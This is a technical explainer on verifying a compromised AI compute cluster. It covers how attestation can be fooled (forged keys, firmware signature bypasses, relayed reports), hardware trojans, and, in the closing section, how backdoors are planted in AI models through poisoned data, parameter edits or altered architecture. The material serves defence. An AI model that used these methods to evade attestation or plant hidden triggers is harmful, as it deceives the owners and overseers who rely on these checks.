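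Current products don't meet all of these requirements. The draft notes that NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs depend on a protected area of the server's CPU to isolate memory and verify code, and that commercial security claims exclude physical attacks. It also warns that signature checks wouldn't stop an adversary from leaking data by combining individually approved operations. The draft targets 2028 or 2029 and leaves open whether suitable accelerators will exist by then. An owner restarting a machine in 2026 can use the draft to identify gaps but can't add the missing hardware.

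### What a passing report establishes

If the root of trust can be relied on, a passing attestation report establishes that, at start-up, a genuine device loaded code whose hashes match the reference values. This applies only to the parts that were measured and had reference values. NVIDIA presents attestation as confirmation that systems are "authentic, unmodified, and operating as intended", but a passing report does not establish the last of these.

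Code that matches its reference value can still be harmful. Genuine firmware with serious flaws would pass attestation, and so would firmware that a supplier had altered before calculating the reference value.

A fresh nonce proves that the signature is recent, but the hashes in a TPM may date from a start-up months ago. If an intruder exploits a flaw in a running program and stays in working memory, the hashes in the next report will be the same as before, even though the signature is new.

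The measurements also usually end once the operating system has started. Velvet Ant's altered login modules were ordinary files that Linux loads later, so a server containing them could pass every check in the five-step exchange. Linux can measure such files too, but the owner needs a reference value for each one and must update these values whenever the software changes.

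## How a compromised machine can pass attestation

Attestation can also give a false result for the parts it does cover. A component may accept altered firmware as genuine, or an adversary may have a copy of the key that signs the component's reports. Researchers have demonstrated both on recent servers, and some of the fixes don't help if an adversary accessed the machine before the fixes were released.

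### Faulty signature checks

A BMC should install new firmware only if the manufacturer has signed it. The server maker Supermicro needed three attempts to get this check right. In *Broken Trust*, a report for the firmware-security company Binarly, Ivanov (2025) traced the failures to the design of the check.

The BMC hashed the signed regions of an update file and checked the hash against the manufacturer's signature. It read the list of those regions from the file itself, so someone with administrator rights on the BMC could submit a file whose list left out code they had added. The signature check would pass, and the BMC would install the whole file, including the added code.

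NVIDIA's security researchers found the original flaw, and Supermicro patched it in January 2025 by restricting what the list could contain. Binarly then found a way around the patch, now catalogued as CVE-2025-7937, and a similar flaw, CVE-2025-6198, in other Supermicro boards. *Broken Trust* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2026), a Binarly conference talk, reports that Supermicro fixed both in September 2025 and that Binarly bypassed both fixes in October. *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) explains that one of the September fixes had removed the checks added by the January patch.

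Supermicro released its third set of fixes in January 2026. On one family of boards, the BMC now checks that the list it reads is part of the signed content. On the other, it accepts only fixed positions for the signed regions. Ivanov reviewed the new code and concluded that it blocks this kind of attack, but noted that Supermicro still signs with the same keys and that, on one board, the new check runs in the BMC's ordinary operating system instead of the protected area where the old check ran. An intruder who already controls the BMC could therefore bypass the new check on that board.

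The flaws also affected a root of trust on one board, the X13SEM-F. This feature is supposed to stop altered BMC firmware from starting, but Binarly found that it checked only the bootloader, so the BMC still ran an altered operating-system core. An attestation report that covered only the bootloader would have matched its reference values.

Installing the fixed version prevents new tampering by this route, but an existing implant could fake the update, as iLOBleed did. The owner therefore still has to rewrite the chip externally. Supermicro lists more than 120 affected board models and warns that some need a transition version before the fixed one.

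It is unclear whether anyone has used these flaws in an attack. Supermicro knows of no malicious use of the two that it fixed in January 2026. For CVE-2025-7937, a CISA assessment dated 20 September 2025 lists no exploitation, according to the vulnerability database GCVE (2025). Five days later another catalogue marked the same flaw as exploited, with a confidence of 0.70, according to CIRCL's *CVE-2025-7937* (2025), but that claim remains unconfirmed.

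### Old firmware with a valid signature

Binarly also rolled the X13SEM-F's BMC firmware back from version 01.04.15 to 01.02.33, which still had a valid signature. Supermicro's January 2026 fixes block such downgrades on the boards that Ivanov tested.

A manufacturer can't always add rollback protection later. AMD's Milan server processors, used in Dell's PowerEdge XE8545, contain a small security processor that starts before the main cores and signs attestation reports. The first code this security processor runs is fixed in the silicon. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) exploited a flaw in that code to run their own program on the security processor.

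AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) calls this a legacy attack and says firmware released since 2021 prevents it. Shen and Qin point out that Milan still accepts the older firmware, so an adversary can reinstall it. However, AMD had planned for rollbacks by making the signing key depend on the firmware version.

Each chip has a permanent secret, and each piece of firmware has a security version number from 0 to 255. In simplified form, firmware with version *v* receives the secret after the chip has hashed it this many times:

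number of hashes = 255 − *v*

Version 10 receives the secret after 245 hashes and version 4 after 251. Hashing version 10's value six more times gives version 4's, but getting version 10's value from version 4's would require reversing the hash. An adversary who reinstalls version 4 can therefore sign reports only as version 4, and a verifier that requires version 10 will reject them.

The scheme fails if anyone learns the permanent secret, because every version's key can be calculated from it. The chip stores the secret in fuses, tiny links that each record one bit permanently. Shen and Qin found that the chip blocks software from reading these fuses but lets it write to them, and they used such writes to work out the secret. They could then forge reports for any version, including versions AMD has never released.

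The attack requires full control of the server and the ability to rewrite its start-up chip. Shen and Qin rewrote the chip through the server's BMC, so an intruder with access to the management network might not need to enter the building.

AMD said that no action was necessary, because the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed. That is little help to the owner of a machine that was once compromised. An adversary could have copied the secret during the intrusion and could still use it years later, because current firmware doesn't change it.

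The theft may leave a trace, because nobody can reset a fuse. An attacked chip could later produce a key that doesn't match AMD's certificate, or refuse AMD's own firmware. If a Milan server fails attestation after a clean reinstallation, the examiner should investigate the processor before trying again.

Shen and Qin propose write-protecting the fuses and making the signing key depend on a hash of the firmware as well as its version, but these changes are mainly for future chips. They demonstrated the whole attack only on Milan, and AMD's two later designs, Zen 4 and Zen 5, have an extra check that blocks its first step. The owner of a Milan server that an intruder fully controlled can either replace the processors or stop counting their attestation reports as evidence.

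### Copied signing keys

Three attacks published in 2025 broke Intel and AMD processors' protections for *confidential computing*. In confidential computing, the processor encrypts a program's memory so that even the server's administrator can't read it, and signs a report stating that this protection is in place. The attackers fitted a small circuit board, called an interposer, between the processor and a memory module.

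| Attack | Memory type | Intel server processors affected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | 3rd-generation Xeon | A copied key and forged reports |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | 3rd-generation Xeon | Access to protected memory, despite a check at start-up |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon, Xeon 6 | Copied keys from fully updated servers |

WireTap and TEE.fail exploit memory encryption that always turns the same data at the same address into the same encrypted bytes. Someone who watches the memory traffic can therefore build a dictionary of encrypted values and recognise them when they recur. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) used this in *TEE.fail* to recover the key used to authenticate a processor's reports. They also recovered signing keys from a protected virtual machine on an AMD Zen 5 server.

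Earlier researchers had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons. They also needed to modify the server's operating system. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, reports that WireTap cost about the same and took less than 45 minutes. An adversary who holds a machine for months therefore has far more time than they need.

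Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that its products do not defend against physical attacks of this kind. SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue mitigations. Intel told the researchers that no update could change how its current processors encrypt memory.

The vendors' position is reasonable for a machine that has always stood in its owner's guarded building. It does not help the owner of a seized, returned or second-hand machine, because the adversary had the physical access that the vendors exclude. The DGX H100 uses 4th-generation Xeons, so TEE.fail is also relevant to the 127-server installation.

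A copied key still works after the machine returns to its owner. An implant could carry the key and use it to sign a report containing the expected hashes and a fresh nonce. The verifier would find a genuine certificate and a valid signature, even though the hashes were not computed from the running code.

Suppose a returned server has a 10% chance of having an implant in firmware that attestation covers. Suppose also attestation catches 99% of such implants and a clean server always passes. A pass then lowers the chance of an implant from 10% to about 0.11%. If there is a 30% chance that an adversary who installed an implant also copied the key and can forge the report, a pass lowers the chance of an implant only to about 3.3%.

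Some operators of blockchain services responded to TEE.fail by checking that each server is in a trusted data centre, or by accepting reports only from a list of known processors. These measures block an outsider with a tampered server at home. They don't help if the adversary copied a processor's key before the processor reached the data centre, because the processor will still pass either check.

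Replacing the processors helps because new ones have new keys. The 127 servers contain 254 CPUs, which would cost far less to replace than their 1,016 GPUs. The new processors need to go into servers whose boards and firmware the examiner has already checked, because an implant in either could interfere with the processors.

Keys can also leak without a physical attack. Matrosov and Pagani cite PKfail, in which a private key used for secure boot was publicly available on GitHub for six months. The remedy is to remove the leaked key from every machine that trusts it, then re-examine whatever started while the machines still trusted it.

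### A report from a different, healthy machine

An adversary can sometimes pass attestation for a part without copying that part's key. After learning to forge Intel's attestation reports, Chuang and colleagues presented a report from an NVIDIA GPU in a different computer as if it came from their own. They passed NVIDIA's check while running two applications with no protection.

A compromised server can pass attestation even when the verifier sends a nonce. It forwards the nonce to a healthy GPU elsewhere and returns that GPU's signed report. The report is fresh, genuine and accurate, but it describes another machine.

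Timing the reply is unlikely to expose the relay. A signal takes about one millisecond to travel 100 kilometres through optical fibre and back, and a security chip's signing time can easily vary by more than that.

Comparing device identities is more effective. In the 127-server installation, the verifier should receive 1,016 GPU reports with 1,016 different identities, each matching the inventory entry for that server and slot. This check exposes a report from a GPU outside the cluster, as well as a healthy GPU inside it that supplies the reports for two slots.

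The comparison relies on an inventory made before the adversary had access. Someone in possession of the machine could have replaced a genuine GPU with an altered one and kept the original running elsewhere to answer attestation requests, so the reported identity would still match the purchase records. Isolating the machine during the check prevents this, because the altered GPU needs a connection to relay requests to the original. The examiner can go further by attesting one server at a time, with the others switched off and only the verifier connected. If the same device passes in normal operation but gives no report in isolation, the examiner should suspect a relay.

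### Revocation lists and certificates after a long shutdown

Secure boot keeps a list of signatures and certificates that it accepts, and a *revocation list* of programs that it must refuse even though their signatures are valid. If a machine has been off for a year, its revocation list is missing any programs that Microsoft or a hardware maker revoked in that time, so secure boot still accepts them.

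In 2025, Binarly found a flaw in a start-up program that carried Microsoft's signature. An attacker could use it to bypass secure boot on any machine that accepted the certificate behind that signature. Microsoft responded by adding the hashes of 14 programs to the revocation list. A server switched off before that update would still run all 14 when switched back on. The security company ESET found malware called HybridPetya that exploits another signed start-up program in the same way, but only on outdated systems.

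A machine that stopped in October 2025 would also lack later processor fixes. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists firmware updates for its server processors dated between November 2025 and January 2026. AMD notes that the Milan update left the bootloader's version number unchanged and lists a separate status bit instead, so a verifier that compared only version numbers could miss that the fix was absent.

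Some machines have no update available. Binarly tracks about 10,000 recent device models and considers roughly a quarter of its collection abandoned, because the makers have not released new start-up firmware for two years.

A related problem is that secure boot on most servers relies on certificates that Microsoft issued in 2011, which began to expire in 2026. This includes servers that run Linux, because Linux distributors usually have Microsoft sign their first bootloader. Microsoft issued replacement certificates in 2023.

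| 2011 certificate | What it approves | Expired |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Corporation KEK CA | Changes to the lists of accepted and refused programs | June 2026 |
| Microsoft Corporation UEFI CA | Other companies' start-up programs, including Linux bootloaders | June 2026 |
| Microsoft Windows Production PCA | The Windows bootloader | October 2026 |

An expired certificate doesn't normally stop a server from starting, because start-up firmware generally ignores the expiry date. A bootloader that Microsoft signed in 2020 still runs. But Microsoft signs new bootloaders and revocation lists with the replacement certificates, and a server that has only the 2011 set will reject them. That server may start normally but be unable to install revocations for newly discovered flaws.

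The verifier, by contrast, usually does check dates, so it may reject an uncompromised device whose certificate has expired. Operators should get current certificates from the manufacturer rather than switch off the date check, which would also let through certificates that ought to fail. They should also check the servers' clocks. If a clock battery has run down, the server's date can be years in the past, and software that relies on that date will treat an expired certificate as valid.

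The order of the updates matters, because each step depends on earlier ones.

1. On a separate computer that the adversary never controlled, download the current firmware, reference values, certificates and revocation lists. Check their signatures there, using a correct clock.
2. With the server unplugged, and after copying the old contents as evidence, write current firmware to the BMC and start-up chips with an external programmer.
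3. Start the server in isolation and set its clock.
4. Add the 2023 certificates, beginning with the one that approves changes to the lists.
5. Install a current bootloader signed under a 2023 certificate, and confirm that the server starts from it.
6. Install the current revocation list.
7. Update the GPUs, network cards and other devices, then disconnect all power so that every update takes effect.
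8. Request new attestation reports and compare them with the current reference values.

If the operators installed the revocation list before the new bootloader, the server might reject its current bootloader and fail to start. The new certificates also change the value in the TPM's register 7, so it will no longer match the old reference value, and the operators may need the disks' recovery keys.

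This sequence brings the machine up to date but doesn't prove that it was clean before. The first start in step 3 still depends on the GPUs, network cards and drives, which nobody has rewritten yet. Current versions also have flaws. Matrosov and Pagani report that 98% of the start-up firmware released in 2025 contained at least one high-severity vulnerability.

### Changes after start-up

Restarting the machine and repeating attestation limits how long a change to working memory can last, but neither the start-up hashes nor Linux's file measurements can reveal an attack that changes memory through the hardware.

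*Rowhammer* is an attack of this kind. Memory chips store bits as electric charge in rows of cells. A program that accesses one row many thousands of times can make charge leak from neighbouring rows until some bits flip. An ordinary program can use carefully chosen flips to gain full control of the operating system without altering any files.

*Towards Remote Attestation of Microarchitectural Attacks* (Herrmann, Draissi and colleagues, 2026) describes HammerWatch, a system that adds signs of Rowhammer to attestation reports. It collects reports of flipped bits from error-correcting memory, which servers normally have, and alerts from a recent addition to the DDR5 standard that counts how often each memory row is accessed and raises an alert when the count is too high.

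HammerWatch adds each event to a TPM register the same way measured boot does. An intruder who takes over the operating system can stop later entries but can't remove the ones the attack caused. After every restart, the verifier sends a secret, which the server hashes into the register and then deletes, so that the intruder can't build a harmless-looking record from scratch. The verifier accepts a server only if the record contains fewer than three memory errors and fewer than three alerts.

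Herrmann and colleagues tested this on 10,000 harmless and 10,000 malicious access patterns, and the verifier classified all of them correctly. With no false alarms in 10,000 trials, the true false-alarm rate is probably below 0.03%. At 0.03%, an operator who checked 127 servers every hour would still get nearly one false alarm a day.

The real rate could be quite different, because the tests used simulated memory and patterns that the team generated itself. Software on current servers can't see the row-counting alerts, so it could use only the memory errors. Memory also fails without an attack, and more often in data centres, so a rule of three errors might flag many ageing machines that haven't been compromised.

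HammerWatch provides little evidence of what happened before a shutdown. The register resets at every restart, so the earlier record is useful only if a verifier collected it beforehand. Herrmann and colleagues also assume that the TPM is sound and that the attacker never had physical access to the server. An operator could use such a system to notice a new attack after a restart, but not to rule out compromise in a machine that an adversary once possessed.

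## Inspecting boards and chips

An adversary can solder a part onto a board, or have a chip's circuitry changed, without altering any firmware. Reading the firmware chips wouldn't reveal this, and attestation might not either. The examiner has to inspect the hardware itself, which is slow and sometimes destroys it, so the first question is whether the earlier adversary could have changed hardware at all.

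### Who could have changed the hardware

A remote intruder can come closest to altering circuitry by rewriting the stored file that sets a programmable logic chip's internal wiring.

An adversary who had possession of the machine could alter its boards and swap whole chips, but changing the circuitry inside a genuine chip is much harder. A specialised laboratory can open a chip's package and reroute a few connections with a beam of ions, but only on one chip at a time and at some risk of ruining it. It would be easier to replace a small chip, such as the one that stores the BMC's firmware, with a custom-made lookalike. Making a counterfeit GPU that performed like the real one would require one of the few factories that can produce such chips.

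A hardware trojan, a malicious change to a chip's circuitry, normally enters during design or manufacture. Most chip companies send their finished layout files to an outside factory. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) describes several people who could alter those files: someone who intercepts the transfer, someone who breaks into the factory's file storage, or a single employee with access to the files. The factory would then make the altered chip by its usual process, without anyone else there taking part in the tampering.

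The date of manufacture rules out many suspects, since an intruder who first broke in during 2026 can't have changed the circuitry of a GPU made in 2023. After an ordinary remote break-in, the examiner can usually skip inspecting the boards and chips. If a hostile party had the machine for months, the boards are worth inspecting carefully, and so are the chips if that party also had influence over a chip designer or factory.

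### Comparing a board with a known-good one

The cheapest inspection is visual. A technician photographs both sides of the board, uses software to overlay the pictures on those of a known-good board of the same revision, and then has to explain every difference. Many differences are legitimate because manufacturers change suppliers for small parts during production, so the manufacturer's parts list helps a great deal.

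X-rays show what a camera can't, including the solder joints under a chip, the inner layers of the board and the outline of the silicon inside a package. They can reveal that a correctly labelled package contains silicon of the wrong size, or two pieces instead of one. They reveal little about the circuitry, because silicon is nearly transparent to the kind of X-rays used at security checkpoints, as *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (2023) explains.

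Either method should find an interposer like the one in the TEE.fail attack, unless the adversary copied the processor's keys and then removed the interposer.

### Bloomberg's report of added chips

In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported in *The Big Hack* that Chinese military operatives had arranged for factories to add chips not much bigger than a grain of rice to Supermicro's server boards. The chips supposedly connected to the BMC and let intruders tamper with the server's operating system. Bloomberg, citing 17 unnamed people, said the operation had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon.

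Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied Bloomberg's story in detail. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies. In December 2018, Supermicro told customers that an outside firm had tested a sample of its boards and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its story and published a second one in 2021, which Supermicro also rejected.

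Bloomberg never published a recovered chip, an X-ray of an affected board or a laboratory report. Supermicro's evidence was limited too, since tests on a sample of boards can't rule out a few altered ones made for chosen customers. Bloomberg's specific claim still looks weak, because if 30 companies had received such boards, somebody would probably have presented one in the eight years since.

Researchers have fitted working interposers to servers, which shows that the general method Bloomberg described is feasible. Whether or not Bloomberg's report was right, the owner of a returned machine has good reason to compare its boards with known-good ones.

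### Electrical and power fingerprints

A technician can also send a short electrical pulse along a connection and record its echo. An added part changes the echo, even if it sits between the board's layers where a camera can't see it. The technician can compare the echo with one from a known-good board.

A technician can also compare power use by running the same program on a suspect chip and a known-good chip and measuring the current each draws. Extra circuitry draws extra current, but on a large chip the difference may be far too small to detect.

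NVIDIA's H100 GPU has about 80 billion transistors and can draw 700 watts. A trojan with 1,000 transistors, each drawing an average share, would use about 9 millionths of a watt. If normal manufacturing variation made two genuine GPUs differ by only 1%, the difference would be 7 watts, about 800,000 times the trojan's draw. Measuring one small region of the chip at a time narrows this gap, but a dormant trojan may draw even less than an average share.

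### Why functional tests can't settle the matter

In a functional test, the examiner gives a chip inputs and checks the outputs against the correct answers. This finds broken chips and crude trojans. Dorschel and colleagues recommend it as a routine check because it is cheap and harmless, but they warn that a trojan with a rare enough trigger can go undetected by any realistic set of tests.

Suppose a trojan acts only when a particular 64-bit number appears at an input. There are 2⁶⁴ possible 64-bit numbers, so trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 585 years. A year of testing would have a 0.17% chance of finding the trigger.

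The search time depends heavily on the length of the trigger. Trying every 32-bit number at the same rate takes just over four seconds, so functional tests can rule out short triggers at the inputs they cover. If the owner shared the 64-bit search among all 1,016 GPUs in the 127-server installation, it would take about seven months. An adversary could raise that to about 590 years by making the trigger ten bits longer.

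Even a complete search works only if the examiner knows where the number has to appear and would notice its effect. A trojan might respond only to two numbers in a row, or change a hidden setting while the chip still gives correct answers.

### A2, a trojan without a secret number

*A2: Analog Malicious Hardware* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) describes the A2 trojan, which relies on a capacitor, a component that stores electric charge, instead of waiting for a particular number. The adversary places the capacitor in an unused spot on the chip beside an ordinary wire. Each time the wire switches between 0 and 1, a little charge moves into the capacitor. The charge leaks away between switches.

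Suppose, for example, that each switch of the wire adds two units of charge, one unit leaks away on every tick of the chip's clock, and the trojan triggers at 100 units. A normal program switches the wire once every ten ticks, so the charge leaks away long before the next switch. The adversary's program switches it on every tick, so the charge grows by one unit per tick and the trojan triggers after 100 ticks.

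The full capacitor then forces one stored bit to change. In the demonstration, this bit recorded whether the running program had administrator rights, so changing it could let an ordinary user's program take over the processor. Yang, Hicks and colleagues had a physical chip made with the trojan in it, and a varied set of ordinary test programs did not trigger it.

A2 is harder to find than a trojan that compares inputs with a secret number. That comparison requires a fair amount of extra logic, whereas A2 can be as small as a single gate. Standard design tools treat a wire as either 0 or 1, so they don't model the charge building up beside it. A functional tester would have to switch the right wire at the right pace to trigger A2, and nothing in the chip's specification suggests which wire that is.

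The A2 demonstration used a small open-source processor, and there is no public evidence of anything like it in a commercial chip. The adversary would need access to the chip's layout before manufacture and, later, a way to run a program on the machine. A user account might be enough to run the program.

### Adders that wear out early

A chip that gives only correct answers today may still contain a trojan that will make it fail later. *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (Heidary and Joardar, 2026) describes one that needs no extra circuitry and no trigger.

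AI accelerators spend most of their time multiplying and adding, and each multiplier contains many small circuits called adders. An adder takes three bits and produces their sum. The order of the bits doesn't matter, since 1 + 1 + 0 and 1 + 0 + 1 both make 2. An adversary can therefore swap the wires that lead into an adder without changing any answer.

The swap does change which transistors wear fastest. Some types of transistor slow down with use, mainly while they are switched on. Heidary and Joardar's method searches for the wiring that keeps certain transistors on for longer, so that they age faster. Manufacturers leave some spare time in each clock tick to allow for normal ageing. Once the adders containing these transistors use up this margin, some results arrive too late and the multiplier gives wrong answers.

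In simulations whose timing allowed for four years of normal ageing, the fully rewired 8-bit multiplier gave late results for 16% of possible inputs after four years of use. A 16-bit multiplier did so for 35%. AI models running on such hardware kept their accuracy at first but later became less accurate. After four years, the average loss of accuracy was 51% for image-recognition networks but only 14% for transformers, the type of model behind current chatbots.

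Heidary and Joardar's results come entirely from simulations of a 22 nm manufacturing process, which is much coarser than the one used for current accelerators. They assume the attacker is a dishonest factory or an outside supplier of part of the design, so someone who had only the finished machine couldn't carry out this attack.

The shutdown period hardly affects this trojan, because the transistors age while they are working. Setting the clock forward wouldn't expose it, but running a few sample chips hot and at a raised voltage might, since heat and higher voltage speed up ageing. The attack can sabotage a machine but not steal from it. The errors grow gradually, so an owner who keeps checking the arithmetic during operation has a reasonable chance of noticing them.

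### Taking a chip apart under a microscope

The most direct way to find a trojan is to look at the circuitry. In 2023, Puschner, Moos and colleagues reported the best-known public trial of this method in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*. They used four chips from successive manufacturing generations, labelled 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm. Smaller numbers mean denser circuitry.

The red team had to plant changes, and the blue team had to find them without knowing where they were. Nobody could alter the finished chips, so Moos altered the design files instead, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. If he deleted a logic cell (a standard block of a few transistors that performs one simple operation) from the file, the real chip appeared to contain an extra one. Each chip had four apparently added cells and six apparently replaced ones.

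The blue team ground and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip until the lowest layer was visible, then photographed that layer with a scanning electron microscope. Software matched the images with the design file and cut out a picture of every cell. It then searched the places that should have held only filler for vias, the tiny vertical connections that mark a working cell. It compared each remaining cell with a reference picture of the same cell type.

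The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes among 3.4 million cells. Dorschel and colleagues later analysed the same images by comparing the exact positions of the vias, and found all 24 replaced cells.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Added cells found (2023) | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| False alarms for added cells (2023) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
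| Replaced cells found (2023) | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms for replaced cells (2023) | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| Replaced cells found (2026) | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| False alarms for replaced cells (2026) | 30 | Over 5,000 | 16 | 91 |
| Time to take the images | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |

All three misses and 70% of the 517 false alarms in 2023 were on the densest chip. Dust and debris caused some of the false alarms. On the 28 nm chip, a single speck can cover a whole row of cells, according to Ruhr University Bochum. The newer method did badly on the 65 nm chip because it misclassified bright flaws in the images as vias.

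#### Cells that look the same

Dorschel and colleagues found a problem that better images wouldn't solve. Some cells with different functions have their vias in identical positions. The 28 nm chip had five such pairs. Four of them consisted of a buffer, which passes a bit on unchanged, and an inverter, which flips it. The original trial didn't test these pairs, because the red team picked its replacements at random.

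To see what an adversary could do, Dorschel and colleagues swapped two cells in the 28 nm version of a small processor's design. The altered processor would treat every program as having the highest privileges. They tested the change only in simulation. They point out that this trojan would be exposed as soon as an ordinary program tried something forbidden, so a stealthier version would need a trigger and many more altered cells.

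Two measures can help with new chips, but not with existing ones. Designers can avoid the problem by leaving out the lookalike cells, which increased area by only 0.013% and power use by 0.022% in the 28 nm design. They can also search a design for weaknesses before manufacture, and *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI tools that help with this.

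#### Chips as dense as current accelerators

No one appears to have published a trial of this kind on a chip as dense as a current AI accelerator. Dorschel and colleagues expect lookalike cells to become more common as circuitry shrinks, though they had only one 28 nm chip to base this on.

Chip size is a further obstacle. The blue team needed 36 hours to photograph 0.962 square millimetres of the 28 nm chip. The H100's main chip measures 814 square millimetres, so at the same speed one microscope would need about 30,500 hours, or three and a half years. Several faster microscopes would shorten the job, but the H100's smaller circuitry needs finer images, and halving the width of each pixel would quadruple the number of pixels.

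A chip with a billion cells would also produce about 62,000 false alarms, even at the newer method's rate on the 28 nm chip. The owner would need NVIDIA's design files for the comparison. Without them, the owner could only compare one GPU with another, which would miss a trojan present in both.

X-rays from a particle accelerator can image circuitry this fine without stripping away its layers. In 2024, researchers in Switzerland used them to make a three-dimensional image of a tiny fragment of a commercial chip, with details as small as 4 nanometres. Collecting the data took 40 hours, and an accelerator upgrade could in theory cut that to one hour, according to Fattaruso in *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips*. Because the sample was so small, scanning a whole GPU this way is still a long way off.

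For now, close inspection destroys the chip, so the owner can examine only a sample. By the earlier sampling formula, a 95% chance of catching an alteration present in a tenth of the GPUs would require destroying at least 29 of them. Sampling works better against a trojan in the factory's layout files, because every chip made from those files contains it and one GPU might be enough. It would probably miss a few GPUs that somebody swapped by hand.

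### China's questions about the H20

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a GPU NVIDIA designed to comply with US export limits. According to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025), the regulator cited unnamed American AI experts as saying that NVIDIA had mature technology for locating its chips and disabling them remotely. It also cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips. Two members of Congress had introduced a bill in May 2025 to require "security mechanisms" that detect smuggling.

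NVIDIA replied that its chips have no backdoors that would give anyone remote access or control. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company argued that a built-in kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", since anyone who found it could use it. It distinguished such a switch from optional monitoring software that the customer controls.

Neither the regulator's statement, as quoted by TRT World (2025), nor NVIDIA's reply included test results, and the statement included no explanation of how the supposed functions worked. The bill shows that some American politicians wanted tracking in future chips, but it isn't evidence that the H20 already had it. NVIDIA has a commercial reason to deny a backdoor, but also a strong one not to build one, because it would lose customers everywhere if the backdoor were discovered.

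Within two weeks, Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from using the H20, especially for government work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). That could reflect a secret finding, ordinary caution or a wish to favour Chinese chips, and outsiders cannot tell which.

Even a perfect image of the H20's circuitry might not show whether the chip can be shut off remotely, because NVIDIA could add a shut-off by signing new firmware, without any special circuitry. A worried owner can isolate the GPUs, as with a listening implant, and test each firmware update on a few servers first. Isolation wouldn't help against a GPU designed to stop working unless it receives a message, but a long enough trial in isolation would probably expose that design.

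## Checking stored AI models for hidden behaviour

Clean hardware can still run a backdoored model, so the examiner has to check the stored models separately. The difficulty depends mostly on whether the owner has a trustworthy hash or copy of the model from before the compromise, since checking against one takes minutes. Without one, the examiner has to study the model's behaviour and internal computations using methods that are still experimental.

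### When a trusted hash or copy exists

A trusted computer can hash a 140 GB model in 70 seconds at 2 GB a second. If the result matches the trusted hash, nobody has changed the model at all. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites an attack called TrojFM that changed less than 0.0001% of an eight-billion-parameter model. The backdoor worked at least 93% of the time. Ordinary test questions would probably miss such a small change, but the hash would reveal it.

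If the hashes differ, the owner can restore the trusted copy. An owner who kept only the hash can download a published model again, but may have no clean version of a private model.

The comparison has to cover every file that the software loads along with the parameters. These include the tokenizer, which splits text into the short pieces (tokens) that the model processes, and any adapters, which are small files of adjustments to the parameters. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, used adapters to give a 70-billion-parameter model hidden behaviours, so a matching hash for the main file doesn't rule out hidden behaviours in the adapters. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), an attacker can also put ordinary malware into a model file, and the malware runs as soon as somebody loads the model.

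Signatures let the hashes be distributed with the model. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a tool from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, that signs models of any size or format. NVIDIA and Google have since built the signature format into the sites where they distribute models, according to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025). One signing option uses Sigstore, a service that ties each signature to an account. In Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the person checking a model has to name the account that should have signed it, so a signature from any other account fails.

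An intruder who can rewrite a list of hashes on the cluster still can't forge a signature without the signing key. If that key was also on the cluster, or the intruder stole the account used for signing, signatures dated after the intrusion began can't be trusted. Sigstore keeps a public log of signatures, which helps the owner check which ones predate the intrusion.

Signing can't rule out a backdoor in a model that finished training after the intruder arrived, because the owner may have hashed and signed the backdoor along with the rest of the model. The same problem can arise with a boot image copied from an altered server.

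### How a backdoor gets into a model

Adversaries usually plant hidden behaviour by poisoning the training data. Khilar gives the example of a model trained to answer "Lima" when a user asks for the capital of Peru, even if the user suggests Quito. The adversary adds examples that begin with the phrase "Quartz ledger:" and agree with the user's suggestion. After training, the model answers "Quito" when the phrase is present and "Lima" otherwise. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that the number of poisoned examples needed stays nearly constant as models grow.

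An adversary with access to the finished file can edit the parameters directly. Someone who can change the model's code can instead alter the architecture, the calculations the software performs with the parameters, and leave the parameters unchanged. For example, they could add a step that checks for the trigger and changes the answer when it appears. An altered compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, could add the same step even when the source code is clean.

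Bit flips, such as those the Rowhammer attack can cause, change only the copy of the model in working memory. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format for parameters, flipping one bit can change 0.5 to about 1.7 × 10³⁸. A change that large would probably ruin the model's answers, so an adversary planting a backdoor would look for flips with subtler effects.

| Route | What the adversary changes | Does a stored file change? |
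|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | The examples that the model learns from | The dataset does; the model contains the backdoor from the day training ends, so it has no clean version |
| Direct editing | Parameters in the finished model | Yes, the parameter file |
| Changed architecture | The code or settings that determine the calculations | Yes, but possibly not the parameter file |
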